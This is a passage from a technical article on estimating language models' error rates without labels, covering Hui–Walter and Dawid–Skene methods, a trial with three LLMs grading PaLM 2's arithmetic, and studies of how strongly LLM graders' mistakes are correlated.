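|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 marks wrong | 31% | 17% |
| Grader 2 marks wrong | 28% | 16% |
| Both mark wrong | 17.5% | 6.5% |

Because each grader's *J* shrinks differences between models, the gap between grader *j*'s two naive estimates is *D*ⱼ = *J*ⱼ·*d*, where *d* = *e*_A − *e*_B is the true difference between the models. Here *D*₁ = 0.14 and *D*₂ = 0.12. The covariance of the two graders' verdicts is 0.0882 on model A and 0.0378 on model B. Dividing each covariance by *D*₁*D*₂ removes the Youden indices:

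*k*_A = *e*_A(1 − *e*_A)/*d*² = 0.0882/0.0168 = 5.25

*k*_B = *e*_B(1 − *e*_B)/*d*² = 0.0378/0.0168 = 2.25

These are two equations in two unknowns, and some algebra gives

*d*² = 1 / [1 + 2(*k*_A + *k*_B) + (*k*_A − *k*_B)²] = 1/25

*e*_A + *e*_B = 1 − *d*(*k*_A − *k*_B)

With *d* = 0.2, the error rates add up to 0.4 and differ by 0.2, so they are 30% and 10%. Taking *d* = −0.2 gives the mirror solution, with error rates of 70% and 90%. Hui and Walter rule out this solution by assuming that the established test is better than chance, as any useful test should be.

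Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In a separate group of 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

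The agreement is encouraging, but this was an easy case because both tests were very accurate and the two populations differed greatly. Hui and Walter note that treating the Mantoux test as perfect would have given nearly the same figures for the Tine test.

The method requires the two models to have different error rates. If the rates are equal, both gaps are zero and infinitely many solutions fit. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even when the rates are merely similar, as is common when comparing two versions of a model.

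The method also assumes that each grader is equally accurate on both models. Suppose grader 2 faults 13% of model B's right answers instead of 10%, with nothing else changed. The formulas then give error rates of 25% and 8% instead of 30% and 10%, and every *s* and *t* still looks plausible. Splitting one model's answers by question difficulty creates two populations without a second model, but errors on the hard questions may well be harder to catch.

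### A trial with engineered independence

Corrada-Emmanuel tested the three-grader solution on classifiers designed to make unrelated mistakes. Four small neural networks learned to predict whether people in the American Community Survey had a job. Each network learned from different people's records and a different set of facts about them. In one published test, three of the networks classified 20,000 records, of which 10.0% belonged to people without a job. Majority voting estimated that share at 17.9%, while the independence solution estimated it at 8.9%.

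The networks were not especially accurate, so the method did not depend on excellent graders. However, it used 20,000 items, and the designer controlled what each network learned from, which an evaluator using language models from different companies cannot do.

### Three models grading PaLM 2's arithmetic

NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes a trial in which three language models graded a fourth. Google's PaLM 2 solved arithmetic problems step by step, and GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro and a Mistral model each judged whether its worked solutions, or *traces*, were wrong. All four models are now old. Corrada-Emmanuel chose graders from three companies, hoping that different training would make their mistakes independent, and put little effort into the prompts.

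The traces come from a dataset described by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. At least three people looked for mistakes in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly, so the reference labels are good. Tyen and colleagues deliberately chose 255 arithmetic traces with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones, which means that the high error rate reflects their selection and not PaLM 2's usual performance. Corrada-Emmanuel dropped 19 traces in which the reasoning was sound but the answer wrong, or the reverse. That left 281:

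| Gemini Pro | Mistral | GPT-4-Turbo | Traces | Truly wrong | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| wrong | right | right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | right | wrong | 189 | 169 | 20 |
| right | right | right | 40 | 23 | 17 |
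| | | Total | 281 | 237 | 44 |

The true error rate is 237/281, or 84.3%. The majority vote labels only 45 traces as wrong, for an estimated error rate of 16.0%. Gemini Pro and Mistral passed nearly every trace, and they outvoted GPT-4-Turbo on most of the wrong ones.

The NTQR page reports a much better figure for majority voting, 84.0%, but it uses the package's second majority-vote solution, which assumes that the majority is always wrong. An evaluator without the reference labels would have no reason to choose that solution. The assumption is also false, since the majority was right about 83 traces. Reversing the majority's verdicts produces 42 misses and 41 false alarms, which almost cancel by chance.

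The independence solution uses only the "Traces" column. Its covariances are −0.0021 for Gemini Pro and Mistral, −0.0053 for Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo, and 0.0125 for Mistral and GPT-4-Turbo. With *T* = 0.00050, these give *r* = 1.76 and *v* = 0.174, so the error rate is either 77.6% or 22.4%. At 77.6%, two of the three graders are better than chance, so that is the solution under the usual assumption.

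| | True value | Independence solution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini Pro, *s* | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini Pro, *t* | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral, *s* | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| Mistral, *t* | 97.7% | **103.6%** |
| GPT-4-Turbo, *s* | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, *t* | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The method appears to work well here. Its estimated error rate is within seven points of the truth, while the majority vote was off by 68. The solution also shows, without labels, that two graders miss most errors and that the third marks about half of the correct traces as wrong.

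### Why the near miss was partly luck

The covariances behind this estimate are mostly noise. For two graders whose verdicts are nearly unrelated, the standard error of the covariance is about √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*], where *n* is the number of answers. With 281 traces, the standard error is about 0.005 for Gemini Pro and Mistral and 0.007 for Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo. Both are larger than the covariances, so the data don't show whether those covariances are positive or negative.

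Changing a single verdict can move the estimate by about 30 percentage points. All three graders agreed that two traces were wrong. If Mistral had passed one of them, the estimate would have been 47% instead of 77.6%. Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo marked another 19 traces wrong that Mistral passed. If Mistral had also marked one of those wrong, the formula would have given an error rate of 109%, with a mirror solution of −9%.

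The graders' mistakes were not quite independent either. NTQR reports that the largest error correlation between any two graders was about 1.2%. This figure is the covariance between Mistral's and GPT-4-Turbo's errors on the wrong traces, and it is not small compared with the other numbers in the calculation. GPT-4-Turbo also caught all 26 wrong traces that Mistral caught, but if their errors had been independent, it would have caught about 23 of them. As a result, the two graders' overall covariance was 0.0125, whereas their accuracy alone would have produced 0.0042.

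Assuming independence means attributing the whole 0.0125 to accuracy. This gives Mistral an estimated Youden index of 0.17, about twice the true value of 0.09, which raises its estimated specificity above 100%.

The formulas would have given a better estimate with stronger graders. Corrada-Emmanuel also reversed Gemini Pro's and Mistral's verdicts on the traces that were actually wrong, so that both graders catch about nine errors in ten. With these altered counts, the covariances are roughly three to seven times their standard errors, and the formulas give an error rate of 86.1%. The majority vote's estimate is slightly closer, at 83.6%.

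### Impossible values as a warning

The formulas can give results below 0 or above 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, treats this as an advantage over majority voting, which always returns a possible error rate, even when it is wrong. An impossible result shows that independent graders could not have produced exactly these verdicts.

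An evaluator can only sometimes detect a problem from the estimated error rate alone. If the graders are independent, the product of the three covariances is *v*³*J*₁²*J*₂²*J*₃², which cannot be negative. A negative product leads to an error rate outside the possible range or to the square root of a negative number. When the product is positive, the estimated error rate always lies between 0 and 100%, and an impossible *s* or *t* may be the only sign of a problem. This happened with PaLM 2, so an evaluator who looked only at the estimated error rate of 77.6% would have missed the problem.

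An impossible value can also come from chance. Mistral's true specificity was 97.7%, so close to 100% that an imprecise estimate will often exceed 100% even if the graders' mistakes are independent. How far a value falls outside the possible range also doesn't show how far off the estimated error rate is. In the version with reversed verdicts, the formulas give Gemini Pro a specificity of 105%, further out of range than Mistral's 103.6%, yet the estimated error rate is within two percentage points of the true rate.

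The usual repair, which Hui and Walter recommend, is to search for the best solution among only the possible ones. For the PaLM 2 traces, NTQR finds the nearest set of whole-number counts, with 217 wrong traces and a Mistral specificity of 64 out of 64. The error rate barely changes, from 77.6% to 77.2%, because forcing Mistral's specificity back to 100% doesn't remove the noise and shared mistakes that distorted the covariances.

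Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a subtler check, which is whether the square root in the solution is an exact fraction. It should be, because the true error rate in a test of 281 traces is a whole number divided by 281. If it isn't, the graders' mistakes had some correlation on that test. The reasoning is sound, but the check will fail almost every time, because even graders with unrelated mistakes rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. The 2023 paper describes the check as more interesting in theory than in practice.

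Plausible values are only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because seven equations in seven unknowns usually have an exact solution whether or not the graders are independent. In experiments with trios of small classifiers, Corrada-Emmanuel discarded the trios that gave impossible results and found no guarantee that the remaining trios' estimates were accurate. A small correlation between graders' errors distorts the estimates most when a grader's sensitivity is close to the share of all answers it marks wrong. The gap between the two is (1 − *e*)·*J*, so it is small for any grader that performs near chance. For Mistral on the PaLM 2 traces, the gap was 0.014.

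With a fourth grader, there are 15 proportions and nine unknowns. The evaluator can use the six extra proportions to test the assumption of independence, but has to fit the model, usually by maximum likelihood, instead of solving it exactly.

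## Fitting the model to many graders

Ten graders can give an answer 1,024 patterns of verdicts. That makes 1,023 free proportions, but there are only 21 unknowns: the error rate and each grader's *s* and *t*. An evaluator could pick three graders and solve for the error rate as before, but the panel contains 120 such trios, and in a finite test each would give a somewhat different estimate. With 1,000 answers, many patterns will never occur, so no values of the unknowns will reproduce all the observed proportions.

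The usual way to settle on one answer is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. For answer *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the probability of its verdicts if it is wrong. Under conditional independence, *A*ᵢ is a product with one factor per grader: *s*ⱼ if grader *j* marks the answer wrong and 1 − *s*ⱼ if not. Let *B*ᵢ be the probability of the same verdicts if the answer is right, with factors 1 − *t*ⱼ and *t*ⱼ. The probability of seeing these verdicts is then

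*e*·*A*ᵢ + (1 − *e*)·*B*ᵢ

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all answers. No formula gives its maximum directly, so a computer has to search for it.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

If the evaluator knew which answers were wrong, finding each grader's *s* and *t* would be a matter of counting. If the evaluator knew *s*, *t* and *e* instead, Bayes' rule would give the probability that each answer is wrong. Dawid and Skene alternate between these two calculations, using a general method called *expectation–maximisation*, or EM:

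1. Label each answer by majority vote, and count to get first values of *e*, *s* and *t*.
2. Compute each answer's probability of being wrong, *q*ᵢ = *e*·*A*ᵢ / [*e*·*A*ᵢ + (1 − *e*)·*B*ᵢ].
3. Count again, but let each answer count as *q*ᵢ of a wrong answer and 1 − *q*ᵢ of a right one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Writing *x*ᵢⱼ for grader *j*'s verdict on answer *i* (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and *n* for the number of answers, the formulas for step 3 are

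*e* = Σ*q*ᵢ / *n*

*s*ⱼ = Σ*q*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ / Σ*q*ᵢ

*t*ⱼ = Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ)(1 − *x*ᵢⱼ) / Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ)

where each sum runs over the answers.

### One pass by hand

The earlier table of three graders and 1,000 answers is a good test because its true error rate is known to be 30%. The majority marked 280 answers wrong, so *e* starts at 0.28. The first grader marked 238 of those 280 wrong, so *s*₁ starts at 0.85. It passed 648 of the other 720, so *t*₁ starts at 0.90.

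Only the first grader marked the next 72 answers wrong. Before the verdicts are taken into account, the odds that an answer is wrong are 0.28/0.72 = 0.389. The first grader's verdict multiplies the odds by *s*₁/(1 − *t*₁) = 8.5, and the other two graders' passes multiply them by (1 − *s*₂)/*t*₂ = 0.247 and (1 − *s*₃)/*t*₃ = 0.242. The odds become 0.198, which is a probability of 0.165. The algorithm therefore counts these answers as 72 × 0.165 = 11.9 wrong answers, while majority vote counts none of them as wrong.

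| Verdicts of graders 1, 2, 3 | Answers | Majority label | Probability wrong | Expected number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 119 | wrong | 0.993 | 118.1 |
| wrong, wrong, right | 56 | wrong | 0.877 | 49.1 |
| wrong, right, wrong | 63 | wrong | 0.788 | 49.7 |
| wrong, right, right | 72 | right | 0.165 | 11.9 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 42 | wrong | 0.724 | 30.4 |
| right, wrong, right | 63 | right | 0.122 | 7.7 |
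| right, right, wrong | 126 | right | 0.068 | 8.6 |
| right, right, right | 459 | right | 0.004 | 1.8 |

The last column adds up to 277.2 before rounding, so the new *e* is 0.277. Counting with these weights also gives new values for the graders:

| | From majority vote | After one pass | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.30 |
| *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | 0.850, 0.775, 0.800 | 0.825, 0.741, 0.746 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 |
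| *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ | 0.900, 0.913, 0.825 | 0.888, 0.897, 0.802 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 |

The sensitivities start too high because each grader is compared with a majority label that it helped to choose. The first pass removes about half of that excess or more, but it slightly lowers the estimated error rate, which is the wrong direction. The estimate starts rising on the second pass and reaches only 28.2% by the fourth. Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure", and further passes keep moving the estimate towards 30%, where the likelihood is highest and the model reproduces all eight counts exactly.

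### Starting values and priors

No pass can lower the likelihood, but the search may stop at a *local maximum*, a point with a higher likelihood than its neighbours but not the highest overall. It can also end at the mirror solution, which has exactly the same likelihood as the true one. A search that started from the reverse of the majority vote would end there, at 70%. The search also fails if it starts by assuming that every grader is worthless (*s*ⱼ = 1 − *t*ⱼ). Every answer then gets the same probability of being wrong, whatever its verdicts, and further passes don't change this.

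Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, warn that a majority-vote start can also lead to a poor local maximum. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, compared a majority-vote start with a more sophisticated one on five sets of labels from paid online workers. The gap was largest on 108 bird images, where the algorithm mislabelled 11.1% from the majority-vote start and 10.1% from the other, a difference of about one image. Majority voting alone mislabelled 24.1%. An evaluator can also run the search from many random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

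A different problem arises in small tests, where a grader's sensitivity can start at exactly 100%, a value the algorithm can never revise. In the PaLM 2 trial, GPT-4-Turbo marked wrong all 45 traces that the majority marked wrong, so starting from the majority vote gives it a sensitivity of 100%. A grader that catches every error cannot have passed a wrong trace, so the algorithm assigns all 47 traces that GPT-4-Turbo passed a zero probability of being wrong. The next estimate of its sensitivity is therefore 100% again, even though 26 of the 47 were wrong.

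A *prior*, the evaluator's view of which values are plausible before seeing the data, can prevent this. It works like adding a few invented verdicts to the data. If the evaluator adds one caught error and one missed error to GPT-4-Turbo's record, its sensitivity starts at 46/47, and later passes can lower it.

The user guide for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, suggests priors for the Dawid–Skene model. With two categories, its prior for a grader's accuracy in each category has a mean of 83% and carries about as much weight as six verdicts. This prior also makes the mirror solution less plausible. The suggested prior for the category rates is centred on 50%, which is a poor fit for a model that rarely errs. Even if the evaluator knew that 5 of 100 answers were wrong, this prior would raise the posterior mean of the error rate to 7.5%. With 50 wrong answers in 1,000, the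 posterior mean would be 5.3%.

### Ranking graders from their covariances

*Spectral methods* avoid the search by working with the covariances between graders. The moment equations give each covariance as *v*·*J*ⱼ·*J*ₖ, so every row in the table of covariances is a multiple of every other row, apart from the diagonal. Such a table is called a *rank-one matrix*, and its leading eigenvector lists numbers proportional to the graders' Youden indices. In the three-grader example, the covariances 0.0882, 0.0735 and 0.063 give the ratio 7 : 6 : 5, so the first grader is the best, but the indices could be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 or all somewhat smaller. Parisi and colleagues therefore use the vector only to rank graders and weight their votes. (*StackingNet*, published in 2026, applies the same result to AI models.) Jaffe and colleagues add a way to find the missing scale. They try each possible error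 rate, work out the *s* and *t* that go with it, and keep the rate with the highest likelihood. In their simulations, this was more accurate than using the third moment. The better starting point for EM that Zhang and colleagues tested also comes from a spectral method, and they prove that, with enough graders and items, a single EM pass from it gives close to the best possible accuracy.

### Good labels and a good error rate

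Most work on combining graders aims to label each answer correctly, but even the most accurate labels obtainable from the grades can give a bad estimate of the error rate.

Suppose the same three graders mark 1,000 answers from a model with an error rate of 5%, and the fitted values of *e*, *s* and *t* equal the true ones. The evaluator mislabels the fewest answers by calling an answer wrong whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds one half. Here that happens only if the first two graders both mark it wrong.

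| Method | Answers labelled correctly | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 94.8% | 8.5% |
| Most probable label | 96.9% | 3.75% |
| Average probability of being wrong | – | 5.0% |

The most probable labels are nearly 97% correct, but they understate the error rate by a quarter. On average, 22 wrong answers are labelled right and only 9.5 right answers are labelled wrong. An answer with a 33% chance of being wrong is labelled right because it falls below the cut-off of one half, and these uncounted chances of error add up over many answers.

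The conflict is worse with weaker graders. If each of three graders has *s* = 0.60 and *t* = 0.75, even an answer that all three mark wrong has only a 42% chance of being wrong. The most accurate labelling therefore marks every answer correct, so 95% of the labels are right but the estimated error rate is zero.

The average of the probabilities avoids this bias because it keeps the fractions. The algorithm already computes this average as *e* in step 3, so the evaluator needs no further calculation. But its accuracy depends on the model, and if the graders share mistakes, the probabilities will be wrong.

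An evaluator should also check that the software estimates *e* rather than fixing it in advance. The Crowd-Kit library from Toloka, a data-labelling company, estimates the category rates along with the graders' error rates. But Zhang and colleagues treat all categories as equally common in the EM step, which fixes *e* at 50% when there are two. With many graders, this may have little effect on the labels, but it can make the average very inaccurate. With the three graders above and a true error rate of 5%, fixing *e* at 50% in step 2 gives an average probability of 19%, even with the correct *s* and *t*.

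Some evaluators only want to know which verdicts a person should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested whether the uncertainty in the Dawid–Skene probabilities identifies a panel's mistakes. On HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting invented content, the majority verdict of six graders was wrong on 19% of items. On the half of the items where Dawid–Skene was most certain, the error rate was still 12%. A score that also used the graders' own stated probabilities lowered this to 8%.

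### Letting the text inform the verdict

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the graders' verdicts. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) also uses the text of each item, by training a small language model, GPT-2, to predict the graders' verdicts from it. The method combines that prediction with the actual verdicts, and one version lets each grader's reliability vary with the text. The method assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent once the truth and the text are known.

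The graders were up to ten small models, now old. These are the percentages of items that each method labelled correctly, on tests of invented content (HaluEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and human preferences between two answers (Chatbot Arena):

| | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 67.5% | 63.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8% | 67.8% | 64.7% |
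| SkillAggregation, text-dependent version | 81.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Dawid–Skene improved on majority voting by less than a point each time. The five-point gain on HaluEval is real but seems to depend on the task. On that task, GPT-2 in effect gave the method another grader. When Sun and colleagues trained it only to imitate the majority vote, it scored 78.8%, higher than the vote itself. On Chatbot Arena, several graders favoured whichever answer came first. Asking them again with the order swapped raised the majority vote's score from 63.9% to 66.3%, a larger gain than either model produced.

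These results are about labels, not error rates. Sun and colleagues' version of Dawid–Skene also fixes the category rate at 50%. Half of the HaluEval items are wrong by design, so that test could not have exposed the problem with fixing the rate. The method also used some human labels, because they chose which trained version to keep using 250 labelled examples per task.

### Ratings on a scale

Graders often give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. Dawid–Skene can handle this, but it treats the five scores as unrelated categories and has to estimate 20 probabilities per grader. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scores to estimate fewer parameters. It assumes that each answer has an unobserved quality on a continuous scale, and that each grader has a set of thresholds, which reflect how lenient it is, and a *discrimination*, which reflects how sharply its scores respond to quality.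 It also estimates how aspects of quality such as coherence and relevance are correlated, so a score for one can help estimate the other.

Ahn drew 100 panels of five language models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. AGORA's ordering of the items matched the human ratings slightly better than Dawid–Skene's. With only 50 items, its rank correlation with the human ratings was higher by 0.026 to 0.030. On the full sets, it was higher by 0.007 for summaries, 0.012 for dialogue and 0.001 for translations.

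Ahn also proves that if quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene's scores stay less accurate than the best possible ones however many items the graders rate, because its few categories cannot represent the differences within each. AGORA does not have this limit if its own assumptions hold. One is that graders are independent given an answer's quality, which is easier to satisfy than independence given only whether the answer is right or wrong. Two graders that both miss subtle errors need not violate this assumption, since the quality scale can include subtlety.

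This advantage is limited when estimating an error rate. A continuous scale has no cutoff between right and wrong, so the evaluator would have to get one from another source. Ahn also proves that with only two categories, the categorical version of AGORA needs as many items as Dawid–Skene. Each method then has two unknowns per grader, so knowing the order of the categories doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

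### Comparing two answers at a time

Other graders pick the better of two models' answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking. If models *a* and *b* have qualities *θ*ₐ and *θ*_b, grader *k* prefers *a* with probability

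1 / (1 + exp[−*γ*ₖ(*θ*ₐ − *θ*_b)])

The ordinary model sets *γ*ₖ to 1 for every grader. Here the data determine it. For two models one unit apart in quality, a grader with *γ* = 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, and one with *γ* = 0.05 picks it 51% of the time. Xu and colleagues estimated values from 0.05 to 3.5 in a mixed panel of eight graders.

Ten language models graded 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena to test the method. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all graders counted equally. Reweighting the graders also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which matched its reputation at the time. But the top three scores were 0.728, 0.725 and 0.701, and the 95% interval for GPT-4 ran from 0.515 to 0.941, so the data barely distinguish the top three chatbots.

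Xu and colleagues also report narrower confidence intervals, with an average width of 0.185 instead of 0.211 in a larger test with 45 models, but the two methods put scores on different scales, so the widths are hard to compare. On Chatbot Arena, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264, but the gap between the best and worst scores shrank by about a third, so the intervals became wider relative to the differences between scores. Their simulations give a better reason to model the graders' reliability. When graders differed in reliability, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the number of comparisons grew, while the new model's intervals still contained them close to 95% of the time.

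The result is a ranking, not an error rate. Adding the same amount to every model's quality changes none of the probabilities, so we can't tell from the scores whether the best model is right 90% of the time or 50%. A high *γ* doesn't prove that a grader is accurate either, because it measures how closely the grader follows the ranking that the whole panel supports. If most of the panel prefers longer answers for no good reason, the graders that prefer them most strongly may get the most weight.

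## How strongly the errors of language-model graders are correlated

Every method described so far treats agreement among graders as evidence about the truth, so its accuracy depends on how often graders make the same mistakes. Several groups measured this in 2025 and 2026 by giving many language models the same items and comparing their mistakes. The mistakes overlapped heavily, even between models from different companies. But the groups did not all measure the same thing, so a figure such as 0.4 or 0.6 is hard to interpret without its definition.

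### Measures of shared mistakes

The *phi coefficient*, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two graders' error records, which have a 1 for each mistaken verdict and a 0 for each correct one. If the graders err on shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the items, and both err on a share *m*₁₂, then

φ = (*m*₁₂ − *m*₁*m*₂) / √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two graders each miss 30 of 100 wrong answers, φ across those 100 answers is 0 when nine of their misses are the same, 0.29 when 15 are the same, and 1 when all 30 are the same.

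φ can reach 1 only if both graders err equally often. If one misses 10% of wrong answers and the other misses 90%, φ among those answers cannot exceed 0.11, even if the second grader misses everything that the first one does.

It also matters which items go into the calculation. Conditional independence concerns wrong answers and right answers separately, but most studies compute φ over all items together. Lenient graders make nearly all their mistakes on wrong answers, so this pooled φ will be positive for them even if conditional independence holds. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids the problem by defining error correlation within one true category at a time. (Its measure is a covariance, the numerator of φ.)

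For multiple-choice questions, researchers also use the *agreement rate when both are wrong*. Among the questions that two models both get wrong, this is the share on which they choose the same wrong option. It doesn't measure how often the two models fail on the same questions. It is also uninformative for right-or-wrong verdicts, because two graders that both misjudge an answer always give the same verdict.

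The *effective panel size* converts φ into a number of independent graders. Averaging the error records of *k* independent graders divides the variance by *k*. If every pair of graders has correlation φ, averaging multiplies the variance by [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k* instead. The number of independent graders that would give the same variance is therefore

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

However many graders the evaluator adds, this number never exceeds 1/φ:

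| φ | 3 graders | 9 graders | 32 graders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The formula ignores how accurate the graders are, so nine nearly useless graders with unrelated mistakes have an effective size of nine. It also requires the correlation between graders' mistakes, but *RoPoLL* (2026) appears to use the correlation between their scores. It reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 graders and derives limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective graders. Accurate graders' scores are correlated because they all depend on the quality of the answers, so these correlations don't measure how many mistakes the graders share.

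### Models that choose the same wrong option

The largest study compares models answering questions, not grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
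| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |

The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and the Helm questions have four. The two results are fairly close when measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, at 34% and 40%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to see which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there. The regression predicts about 13 points more agreement for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

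Some of the similarity has no known explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities. From this they subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models as accurate as those two, then divided by the largest value that difference could take. Unlike φ, this measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Mistakes overlapped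 more in the more accurate bands.

The link with accuracy is worrying because evaluators usually want the most accurate graders. Part of the link may have an innocent explanation, though. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to correct than others, and accurate models may tend to choose the same near misses. A faulty answer key would also produce this pattern, because accurate models would agree on the correct option and all be marked wrong.

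### When the grader makes the graded model's mistake

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the key for marking another's. The grader then passes a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same wrong answer itself, and it faults a right answer whenever it would have got the question wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore too high by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the graded model is right)

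Suppose a grader answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and marks three models, with these invented counts:

| | Weaker, unrelated model | Weaker, related model | Stronger, unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 150 | 150 | 80 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 90 | 135 | 48 |
| Only the graded model right | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 68.5% | 82.8% |
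| Grader's sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The weaker models gain because the grader credits every mistake they share with it, and they lose little because they are seldom right where it is wrong. The related model gains most because it shares more of the grader's mistakes. The stronger model loses because it correctly answers some questions that the grader would get wrong, and the grader cannot recognise those answers as correct.

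The real results followed this pattern. On Helm, Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a grader. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. An evaluator who uses a company's best existing model to compare the company's new model with its older ones would therefore tend to underestimate the improvement.

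A grader that reads an answer before judging it might notice a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested this more realistic case. Nine models, now old, marked free-text answers from 39 models to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

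All nine graders gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. After adjusting for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that testing that would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it worse.

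In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they used the other 16 models' failures to estimate how hard each question was. They then measured how much more often the pair failed together than that difficulty would predict, giving more weight to easy questions. The pairs with a significant excess of joint failures included recent models from different companies, among them GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

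Three of the models then graded the others on new questions. The more a grader shared a model's failures, the less often the answers it passed from that model were correct, compared with its usual record. The rank correlation was 0.51 on multiple-choice questions and 0.44 on mathematics problems.

These two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Even if a grader has the same *s* and *t* for every model, a larger share of the answers it passes will be wrong when the graded model is worse. With *s* = 0.70 and *t* = 0.90, 96% of the passed answers are right if the error rate is 10%, but only 82% are right if it is 40%. The reported correlations are not adjusted for this. They also fall to 0.29 and 0.03 without the extra weight for easy questions.

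### Nine graders from seven families

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine language-model graders contains. The graders came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the reference.

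The panel therefore classified benchmark items rather than marking another model's answers. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, in which the grader picks the better of two responses to a prompt. That task is closer to how evaluators use language-model graders, and the correlation was slightly higher.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
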